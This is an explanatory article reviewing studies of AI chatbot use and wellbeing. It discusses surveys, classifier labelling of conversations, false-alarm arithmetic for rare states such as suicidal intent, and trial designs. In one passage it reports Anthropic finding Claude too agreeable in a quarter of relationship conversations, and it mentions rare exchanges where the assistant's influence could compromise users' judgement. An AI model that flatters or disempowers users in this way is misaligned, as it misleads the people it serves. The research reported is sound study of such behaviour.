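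The study contains some evidence for this kind of selection, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In a model that included the number of close friends and relatives but not intensity, the gap in wellbeing was 0.22 points and barely significant. The study measured this number with only two questions, so the remaining gap probably still reflects some of its influence.

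A second survey of the same people could help establish whether differences in use came before differences in wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who did not.

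How people used chatbots in the first survey had no significant direct association with their wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for their earlier wellbeing and their chatbot use at that later point (coefficients of −0.03 or −0.04). The paper emphasises an indirect path. People who used chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect association was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for self-disclosure.

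The second half of this path again compares use and wellbeing measured at the same time. Suppose a man loses his job in the tenth month, feels miserable and starts talking to a chatbot every night. The second survey would show heavy use and low wellbeing, just as it would if the chatbot had made him miserable. The equation for later use also leaves out earlier wellbeing, so the model doesn't account for the possibility that people used chatbots more because they already felt bad.

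To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers simulated use between the two surveys by mixing the two measurements. The association stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This would be expected if people's current mood affects their current use, but also if only recent use affects mood, so the simulation cannot show which affects the other.

The paper's title attributes the lower wellbeing to less contact with other people. Heavier users did report spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But contact, too, was measured only in the second survey. Depression can make someone avoid friends and talk to a chatbot at home, even if using the chatbot didn't reduce their contact with others.

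Zhang and colleagues scored the 108 people who had stopped as zero on intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. The paper describes these people in one passage as having stopped using chatbots, and in another as having stopped using Character.AI. If some had moved to a different chatbot, their zeros are false, like those of the Facebook users whose phones had no tracker. The main results were similar without these 108 people, so the zeros probably did not produce those results.

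More frequent surveys have also left it unclear whether chatbot use makes people lonelier. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

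Both directions may be real. The abstract presents them that way, with the caution that the analysis was exploratory. The difference may also come partly from the questionnaires, because the broader measure was more stable and so left less change for chatbot use to predict.

### Daily AI use and depressive symptoms

A much larger survey also leaves the direction of causation unclear. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. Respondents reported how often they used "Artificial intelligence (AI)" on a seven-option scale from never to multiple times a day, and 10.3% reported at least daily use. The PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, measured depressive symptoms.

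After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms (a score of 10 or more) than everyone else. Of personal, work and school use, only personal use was associated with symptoms.

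Perlis and colleagues say that their results are consistent with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms causing AI use, or neither causing the other. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson adds that depressed people are known to overestimate their technology use. Over-reporting is common. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), about 60% of TikTok users reported a range that roughly matched their logged time, and almost all the others reported too much.

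A small amount of this error could produce the reported difference in daily AI use. In the raw figures, 12.5% of people with at least moderate symptoms reported daily use, compared with about 9.6% of the rest. Even if the true share was 9.6% in both groups, this difference would appear if about 3% of the non-daily users with at least moderate symptoms wrongly reported daily use. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a provider's logs could rule it out.

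### Heavy use as a warning sign

Heavy use can still be worth a provider's attention. The best argument for usage counts is that they can be a warning sign even if using the assistant doesn't cause unhappiness. If unhappy people use an assistant more, a provider can offer them help whether or not the assistant made them unhappy. Counts also cost almost nothing to collect, cover every user and don't require anyone to read private conversations.

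There is also some evidence that problems are more common among the heaviest users. Perlis and colleagues cite the analysis of ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and MIT, in which some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, those who used generative AI several times a day or more averaged 21.75 on a scale of distress from psychosis-like experiences, compared with 12.71 for less frequent users.

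We can test the argument with the figures from Perlis and colleagues by supposing that a provider had flagged everyone who reported using AI at least daily. The right-hand column is approximate because some people did not complete the depression questionnaire.

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (at least daily use) | 688 | about 1,460 |
| Not flagged | 4,797 | about 13,700 |

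Flagging daily users would have identified 688 of the 5,485 people with at least moderate symptoms, or 13%. Of the people flagged, 32% had such symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. Contacting 1,000 daily users would therefore reach only about 60 more people with these symptoms than contacting 1,000 others. A stricter threshold might not help, since people who used AI several times a day had slightly lower adjusted scores than people who used it once a day.

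Frequent use was a better sign of psychosis-like distress, but still a weak one. Heavy users scored an average of 0.54 standard deviations higher than lighter users. If the scores were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, a randomly chosen heavy user would score higher than a randomly chosen lighter user about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Real logs could work better than these survey answers because they are more exact and a provider could check them for extreme use or a sudden change in one person's habits. A jump from ten messages a day to two hundred seems more informative than a steady fifty, although the person might only have an exam coming up. The surveys can't test whether such changes are related to wellbeing, because each person answered only once.

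How accurate a flag must be also depends on what the provider does with it. Asking a heavy user how she is doing does little harm if she is fine. Limiting her account would be harder to defend, because about two thirds of the daily users in the survey did not have even moderate symptoms. Nearly half of them used AI for work, which had no significant association with depression. Excluding work messages might therefore improve the flag, but the provider would first have to find out what the messages were about, which would remove the count's main privacy advantage.

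## Reading users' states from their conversations

A provider can use a language model to label what users' messages are about across millions of conversations. The labels look much closer to wellbeing than minutes or message counts do, because they have names like "loneliness" and "seeking support".

But the label a classifier (a program that assigns text to categories) gives a message may not match what the user feels. She may not express the feeling in what she types, and the classifier may not detect what she does express. Most of the examples below are invented. The last message comes from the instructions that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, wrote for its sentiment classifier.

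| Felt | Expressed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tense about her landlord | "Make this email to my landlord sound less angry" | Writing help |
| Lonely | "What's a good film for tonight?" | Film recommendation |
| Content, working on a novel | "I can't live without him" | Distress, if the model misses that a character is speaking |
| Possibly suicidal | "I feel such peace thinking about death" | Positive sentiment |

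Human labellers see only what the user expresses in the conversation. If a tense woman asks for help with writing, a labeller and the model may both call her message a writing request. They agree and are right about the text, but neither has detected that she was tense. Agreement with human labels therefore tests only the step from expression to detection. To test the earlier step, from the user's state to its expression, researchers need the user's own report of how they felt.

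The label in the last row is correct under the model's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the model has to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion in the wording. A human labeller who followed the same rule would also call the message positive.

### How a conversation becomes a percentage

The first step is to choose the conversations. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) drew a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from just under two weeks in April 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, concentrated on heavy users. It followed anyone who, on at least one day, was among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in one of ChatGPT's voice modes,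 and added a random sample of other voice users for comparison. Anthropic's sample is better for describing ordinary use. The ChatGPT sample is more likely to include people who rely heavily on an assistant, but it can't show how common they are.

The second step protects users' privacy. In Anthropic's system, Claude summarises the conversations without names or other identifying details. Researchers see only counts and descriptions of groups, and the system drops groups with too few people. OpenAI's system kept the labels and an internal user identifier, and no researcher read the conversations.

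Anthropic first removed requests for content such as blog posts and stories. It then used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify "affective" conversations, in which people sought things like counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample.

Phang and colleagues used 25 yes-or-no classifiers. Five broad ones tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem and dependence. Another 20 tested for specific signs, such as affectionate language, but ran only if a related broad classifier had returned yes. This saves a lot of computing, but the system detects a specific sign only if both stages catch it. If each stage caught 80% of real cases and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 64%.

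Researchers then check some labels by hand. Three people at Anthropic labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and they agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That is respectable for categories with such unclear boundaries, but it is weak evidence for the estimate that 2.9% of conversations are affective. Only about three of 100 random conversations would be affective, so a model that never chose an affective category would agree with a perfect labeller 97% of the time on whether a conversation was affective. Users who share a conversation as feedback may also have different conversations from those who don't.

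The last step combines the labels for each user. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of a person's conversations that triggered each classifier. In their trial data, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. People who talk at length would therefore seem more emotional than others even if they were not. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, a conversation with five messages has a 5% chance of a false flag, and one with fifty has a 39% chance.

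Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this. If m of a conversation's N messages are flagged, the corrected score is the chance that a random selection of K messages contains at least one of them:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, a single flag counts as 1 in a ten-message conversation but 0.25 in a forty-message one. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other users' scores, though the overall pattern stayed similar. Its drawback is that a single sincere confession in a forty-message conversation also counts as only 0.25.

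### ChatGPT's classifiers and its users' answers

Phang and colleagues also surveyed users, so they could compare labels with answers from the same people. More than 4,000 users responded, but the comparison could include only around 400. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the specific ones for expressing affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot.

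The labels therefore reflect something that users also report. But the eleven questions were about ChatGPT, for example whether people would be upset to lose access to it, and none were about how lonely or stressed they were. The match is evidence that the emotional cues reflect how people see the chatbot, though Phang and colleagues take it as evidence that the cues can be useful signals of wellbeing.

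The accompanying trial came closer to testing wellbeing. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered established questionnaires. Those who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often, and those with more social contact triggered them less often. Emotional dependence and problematic use showed no similar pattern, although two of the five broad classifiers look for signs of them. The loneliness result compares average rates between groups, which can differ clearly even when the labels are a poor guide to any one person's state.

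The trial also showed that labels can change for reasons other than how people feel. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal topics, such as a treasured memory, and these participants triggered more classifiers than other participants did. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally lonely at the start, so most of the difference probably came from the assigned topics. If a company added a button that suggested personal topics, its measured rate of emotional use could rise without any change in its users' lives.

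Eight of the 20 specific classifiers look at the assistant's messages or at exchanges between the user and the assistant. One flags a conversation if ChatGPT calls the user "honey". In the trial, a more engaging voice triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more often than a neutral voice did, but not those for the user's messages. Anyone who combined all 20 into one score would have wrongly attributed the effect of the assistant's behavior to a change in its users.

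### Sentiment that rises during a conversation

Anthropic also looked at how users' tone changed during affective conversations. In those with at least six messages from the user, Claude rated the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The tone became slightly more positive on average. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

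Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but says the analysis captured only the language of single conversations, not emotional states. It adds that people may describe a problem at the beginning and discuss it in more neutral words later. If a man starts with "I've lost my job and I can't stop crying" and ends with "OK, I'll update my CV tomorrow", the analysis will show an improvement whether or not he feels better. Some people who felt worse may also have left before their sixth message.

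Even if a user's mood really improved during every conversation, it could still decline over time. Suppose a woman starts every evening at −0.5 and ends it at 0. After a month, the log contains thirty improvements, but she started the last evening no happier than the first. Anthropic could not have seen this, because its sample contained hardly more than one conversation per user.

The company tested its sentiment classifier on public collections of labelled text. The classifier got 92.4% of film reviews right, but only 67.6% of tweets, which it had to sort into positive, negative and neutral. Both tests compare the classifier's output with a label for the text, so neither measures how well it identifies what the writer felt.

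A few recent studies have both text scores and self-reports from the same people. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) is a pilot trial of a platform that teaches mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. The sentiment of participants' writing improved more on the platform than with a general chatbot, but the moods they reported by choosing an emoji did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that had only the text would have reported a benefit. The pilot may have been too small, or the emoji scale too coarse, to detect a real difference. People who practise mindfulness exercises may also start to write in the calm language of the exercises before they feel calm.

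In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a language model scored how much empathy a fitness-coaching chatbot expressed. The significant correlations between these scores and users' answers, such as how useful they found its suggestions, were between 0.14 and 0.25. The scores describe the chatbot's text, so they are an even less direct guide to how the users felt.

Tests of emotion detectors also need participants whose emotions differ. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) uses self-reports as the reference for judging face and text detectors. Before the first conversation, nine of its 20 participants reported calmness and seven reported attention. A detector that always output "calm" would have been right for nearly half the participants.

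### Rare states and false alarms

The states that worry providers most are also the rarest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these initial estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

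For suicide, the share-of-users column includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share-of-messages column also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Suppose that 0.15% of users really do write about suicidal plans in a given week. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of them, and a specificity of 99%, which means that it correctly leaves 99% of all other users unflagged. Among 100,000 users, it would produce these results:

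| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 users with the sign | 135 | 15 |
| 99,850 users without it | about 999 | about 98,851 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are correct, or 12%. The classifier wrongly flags just one in a hundred ordinary users, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the flags. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

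A provider that knows both error rates can still recover the true share. If p is the true share and f the flagged share, then

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, f is 1.1335%, so p = (0.011335 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. The correction works for the total, but it can't identify which 135 of the flagged users were flagged correctly.

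It also depends heavily on the specificity. This table shows the result for the same flagged share if the provider assumes other error rates:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | −0.07% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.26% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.71% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.17% |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but an error of 0.1 points in the specificity changes it by about 70%. An error of 0.2 points in the wrong direction makes the estimated share negative. To know the specificity to within 0.1 points, a provider would need reliable labels for roughly 38,000 users without the sign, so a check on 100 conversations is far too small.

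OpenAI does not state whether it corrected its published figures in this way. If 0.15% is simply the flagged share, the specificity must be at least about 99.85%, because at a lower specificity false flags alone would exceed 0.15%. The true share is still uncertain within that range. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would be 0.16% if the specificity is 99.99%, but only 0.06% if the specificity is 99.9%.

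Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the 0.15% by 800 million weekly users and reported 1.2 million people whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves. With a specificity of 99.9%, the number would be about 445,000. Either number would justify better safeguards, but the difference matters for knowing whether the problem is growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so each 0.01 percentage point now represents at least 90,000 people.

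Human labels may not be accurate enough to measure the specificity precisely. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If they disagreed anywhere near as often about whether a user was at risk, their labels could not distinguish 99% specificity from 99.9%.

Changes to the classifier can also look like changes in users. OpenAI says its classifier has usually underestimated the severity of harmful content that got past its filters, and that it is adjusting the thresholds. Lowering the threshold on a classifier used for counting would immediately raise the flagged share. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones.

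All these error rates apply only to what people write. Suppose 1% of users think about suicide in a given week and 15% of them mention it to the assistant. A perfect text classifier would flag 0.15% of users, so its sensitivity would be 100% for users who mention suicidal thoughts but 15% for all users who have them.

### Wellbeing inferred from Reddit posts

Researchers without access to a provider's logs have looked for emotional language elsewhere. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who discuss Replika, a companion chatbot, on Reddit. They identified 3,451 active users by phrases like "my Replika" and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

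The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. They matched these groups with the Replika users on earlier activity, vocabulary and emotional language, then used a difference-in-differences model, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users.

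The researchers measured loneliness by the share of a person's posts that a classifier flagged as lonely, not by what the person reported. They had trained this classifier on posts from a loneliness forum, and it was right about 90% of the time on test data. They used similar classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts.

Replika users' posts contained more lonely and suicidal language after the first forum post than those of all three comparison groups. The increase was 0.44 to 0.58 for lonely posts, presumably in percentage points, and 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal posts. In a separate estimate from the matched groups, the difference in lonely language was 63 to 106%, which makes it look much larger.

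Comparing changes removes some classifier error. If the error rates stay constant, the formula for f implies that

change in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true share

If sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 90%, the study would find 80% of the true change, so constant error rates make the measured change too small. But if the error rates change, the study can find a change that didn't happen. For example, if specificity fell from 90% to 89.4% after people joined a Replika forum, the flagged share would rise by about 0.6 points even if nobody wrote more about being lonely.

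Such a change is plausible because people in a Replika forum write about companionship, breakups and missing someone, and a classifier trained on a loneliness forum may give posts with those words higher scores. If posts in the Replika forum count towards the outcome, joining the forum could raise the score directly. Leaving out all posts in Replika forums would be a simple test.

The timing is uncertain too, because someone's first forum post may come before they start using Replika or months after. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post from someone who was already lonely and losing friends when they asked whether Replika could help.

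Much of the difference in lonely language also seems to come from the comparison groups. In the results table, the average change is 0.03 for Replika users and −0.30 to −0.47 for the others. The matching may be one reason. If most Replika users are lonely for years, matching would have paired them with people who happened to write about loneliness that year. Many of those people would have written about it less the next year anyway.

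Yuan and colleagues describe their language measures as probabilistic, not diagnostic. They also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions, and some described the withdrawal that the posts might suggest. One said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. Others said the chatbots had made them more confident or helped them prepare for conversations with friends. The interviews make it plausible that both effects occur in some people, but they can't show which is more common.

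### Asking Claude how its users feel

Anthropic's later studies address more specific questions, which makes them hard to compare with the first. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance. This category includes questions about careers, health and money, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled from 2.9%. The study mainly measured how often Claude was too agreeable, which happened in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

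Self-reports are the wrong reference for some of these labels. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude's influence could seriously compromise a user's judgement. It found them in about one conversation in 10,000 to one in 1,000, depending on the subject, and users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably. A user who has handed over her decisions may be satisfied, so a satisfaction rating could miss the problem. At rates this low, the estimates are also highly sensitive to false alarms.

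In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that let outside researchers put their own questions to its system. A laboratory at the University of Oxford asked how people felt in about 250,000 conversations. Early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warmer, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment occurred together in a pattern closely resembling that found in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

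Claude judged the users' feelings and its own behaviour from the same text, so a friendly exchange could raise both ratings. Cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies. The resemblance to web browsing, too, could come from how the ratings were made. A language model has learned from human writing that frustration rarely goes with enjoyment, so its ratings could reproduce the usual pattern even if it often misjudged individual users.

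Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original tests of the system covered only the topics of conversations. In those tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but Anthropic says nobody should cite this figure for judgements about users' emotional states.

The appendix also explains how a badly written question can lead Claude to report feelings that aren't there. If researchers ask for every user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one, and might conclude that someone dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations. Questions about distress carry the same risk unless "nothing notable" is a possible answer. The system is also more likely to flag a harmless conversation than to miss a harmful one, so Anthropic advises against using its open-ended groups to estimate how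 common a problem is.

The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. Nobody could confirm this by reading the conversations, because the system hides them to protect users.

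## Study designs that join logs to what users report

When researchers can't read a conversation to check its label, they can still ask the user how she felt. Studies that join such answers to logs differ in whom researchers ask, when they ask, and whether they randomly assign people to use the assistant.

| Design | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before and after a session | Do users feel better at the end than at the start? | They might have felt better anyway |
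| Prompts triggered by use, plus prompts at random times | Does a person feel different after sessions than at other times? | Her mood may have led to the session |
| Random assignment to versions of an assistant | Does one version leave people better off than another? | Nobody goes without |
| Random assignment to access or abstention | Does having the assistant change how people feel? | Participants know which group they are in |
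| Survey of a random sample of logged users | How do users feel on average? | It can't show what caused the feeling |

### Ratings before and after a session

Yuna is an AI mental health coaching app that employers offer to their staff. Users must rate their mood and stress on sliders before each session, and can rate them again afterwards. In *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*, McAlister, Jewell and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 5,549 users. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, average mood and average stress both improved from 0.54 before sessions to 0.45 after them. Each improvement was about 0.55 standard deviations, which many researchers would call a medium effect.

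The second rating was missing for 75.3% of sessions. Users who gave one averaged 6.66 sessions, compared with 1.85 for those who did not, so the result mostly describes people who liked the app enough to return. A session ends when the user taps "finish", so someone who closes the app in annoyance may never see the second pair of rating sliders. If stress fell by 0.09 in the quarter of sessions with a second rating but rose by 0.03 in the rest, the average change would be zero. McAlister and colleagues got similar results when they used only each person's first rated session, but that check also leaves out every session without a second rating.

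Even complete ratings could mislead, because people tend to open such an app when they feel worse than usual. Extreme ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If a person's ratings vary equally at both times, the second rating to expect is

expected second rating = usual level + r × (first rating − usual level)

where r is the correlation between her deviations from her usual level at the two times. Suppose her usual stress is 0.36, she opens the app at 0.54, and r is 0.5 over twenty minutes. Her expected second rating is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.45. That equals the average after a Yuna session, and in this invented case the app did nothing. In the real data, the users who started worst improved most. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, and so would an app that helps people who need it, and McAlister and colleagues say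 they can't tell the two apart without a control group.

The evidence for lasting improvement is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Stress at the start of a session fell by 0.00029 with each further session, so it would take about 310 sessions to match the 0.09 drop within a single session. The median user had one session. The analysis included only a third of users, and McAlister and colleagues point out that the same trend would appear if people the app did not help stopped using it.

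Three of the four authors work for Fit Minded, a company that Yuna pays to act as its scientific team. The fourth, an unpaid academic, reviewed the analysis plan and the manuscript but did not have direct access to the raw data. The paper describes its limitations openly, but these ties are a reason to want an independent check of the data.

A provider could easily add a comparison group by asking a random tenth of users to wait or read something for twenty minutes and then rate themselves again before the conversation starts, exempting anyone who seems to be in danger. Longer studies need a comparison group just as much. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a student wellbeing app called Flourish, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, though more steeply among students with the app. Without the comparison group, the app would have appeared to cause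 the whole decline, including the part that came from students settling in.

### Prompts triggered by use

Researchers can also use a log to time their questions. Suppose the invented participant's phone prompts her to rate her stress each time she closes the assistant, and her ratings average 4.8 out of 7. To interpret that average, the researcher needs to know how stressed she feels at other times, so the phone should also prompt her at random moments when she has not just used the assistant. If those ratings average 4.0, she reports more stress after sessions than at other times.

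But stress may be the reason she opened the assistant. Asking her at the start of sessions too would help check this. If she averages 5.2 when she opens it and 4.8 when she closes it, she was already tense, and the assistant probably did not cause the difference from her other moments. As in the Yuna study, the question remains whether the assistant caused the drop from 5.2 to 4.8.

Questions after every session would soon annoy heavy users, who might start avoiding the assistant as a result. The software can instead ask after a random quarter of sessions. On average, a person with twelve sessions a day is asked three times a day, and a person with one session a day is asked once every four days. A plain average of all the answers describes the average session and gives the first person twelve times the weight of the second. To describe the average user, the researcher has to average each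 person's answers first, then average those results across people.

Triggered prompts also miss any activity the log doesn't record. When the woman couldn't sleep and asked a question on her phone late at night, a plug-in on her laptop would not have sent a prompt, but a trigger in the provider's own system would have.

There is little evidence on how well this works for assistants. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-week workplace study in which people completed more stress exercises when sensors triggered the prompts than when they followed a schedule, although their stress did not fall significantly more. Those prompts offered exercises instead of asking questions, but the result suggests that good timing can at least increase responses.

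### A wearable as a third record

Shimgekar and colleagues used a fixed schedule in which sixty adults from a university community chatted with a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. Half of them wore an Oura Ring, which records sleep, heart rate and activity, and their chatbot received summaries of these data and of past conversations. The other half's chatbot received only the conversation summaries. Participants rated how pleasant, tense and in control they felt before and after each chat, and completed the Perceived Stress Scale at screening and after the fourth, eighth and twelfth sessions.

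Participants received 60 euros for completing the study, and 769 of the 772 sessions have both ratings, compared with a quarter of the sessions in Yuna's records.

| Group | Stress score at screening | After session 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and conversation summaries | 23.9 | 20.5 |
| Conversation summaries only | 22.4 | 21.6 |

Stress fell by 2.3 points more in the ring group than in the other group over twelve sessions, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.8 points in the ring group's favour to 0.1 against it. The fall within the ring group was significant and the fall within the other group was not, but this does not show that the two falls differed. With 30 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 3.5 points or more.

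The study also did not assign rings at random. Who got one depended partly on which of two flyers people answered, one of which invited them to "experience a smart wearable ring", and partly on quotas and the supply of rings. The ring group started 1.5 points higher, so some of its larger fall may be regression to the mean, as Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge. The later questionnaires also asked how people had felt "recently" instead of over the past month, and people completed them straight after a conversation, which may have lowered the scores in both groups.

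People felt better over the course of a session with either chatbot. At the start of the study, pleasantness ratings rose by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale in the ring group and 0.8 in the other group. Some of the rise was probably recovery from an exercise before the first rating, in which everyone recalled a stressful situation and wrote about it.

The ring adds sensor data to the usage logs and self-reports, but it is not a better measure of stress. Heart rate averaged about four beats a minute lower during chats than in the hour before or after, perhaps only because people sit down to type. Almost half of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or its tracking. The ring logged runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one participant who had slept well that they had slept badly. Only one group wore rings, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's extra information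 from the effect of wearing a ring and thinking about one's sleep. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest running a larger randomised trial and giving everyone a ring.

### Assigning how people chat but not how much

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-week ChatGPT trial whose classifier results Phang and colleagues reported. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

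According to the October 2025 revision of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Random assignment protects only the comparison of conditions. That comparison is evidence against large average differences between voice and text, or between personal and other topics, over four weeks. It can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely, because everyone used it. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is observational, like the links in the companion surveys. A break-up in the second week, for example, could cause both, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove its effect.

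Long panel surveys can ask about changes in people's lives. Folk and Dunn recorded moves, break-ups and other such changes, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*. But a questionnaire can't list everything that makes someone lonely.

To learn about the amount of use, researchers would have to change it at random, for instance by sending half of the participants a daily reminder to chat. The effect per hour is then

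effect per hour = difference in average outcome between the groups / difference in average hours between the groups

If the reminded group uses the assistant for two more hours a week and scores 0.2 points higher on loneliness, the estimated effect is 0.1 points per weekly hour. This assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only through use. Random error in the log doesn't shrink the estimate, because it averages out within each group. Hours missing from the log still inflate it, as they inflate an ordinary regression slope.

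### Assigning access or abstention

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on people's social health and relationships.

The choice of comparison matters in such trials. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted with another new student, chatted with a supportive AI companion or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted with a person became less lonely than the journal group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that apparently discusses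 the same trial, adds that the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. But the review also cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger did.

These trials give people a chatbot they might not otherwise have used. Taking an assistant away is a more relevant experiment for people who already rely on one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day.

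Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (P = 0.028). That group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

The trial used logs to check whether people kept to their assignment. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI assistants and read the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account. That list includes conversations on the phone, which a browser extension usually cannot detect. For other assistants on a phone, the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports. Of the people who completed the last survey of the trial period, 81% in the fourteen-day group and 92% in the one-day group had fully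 complied.

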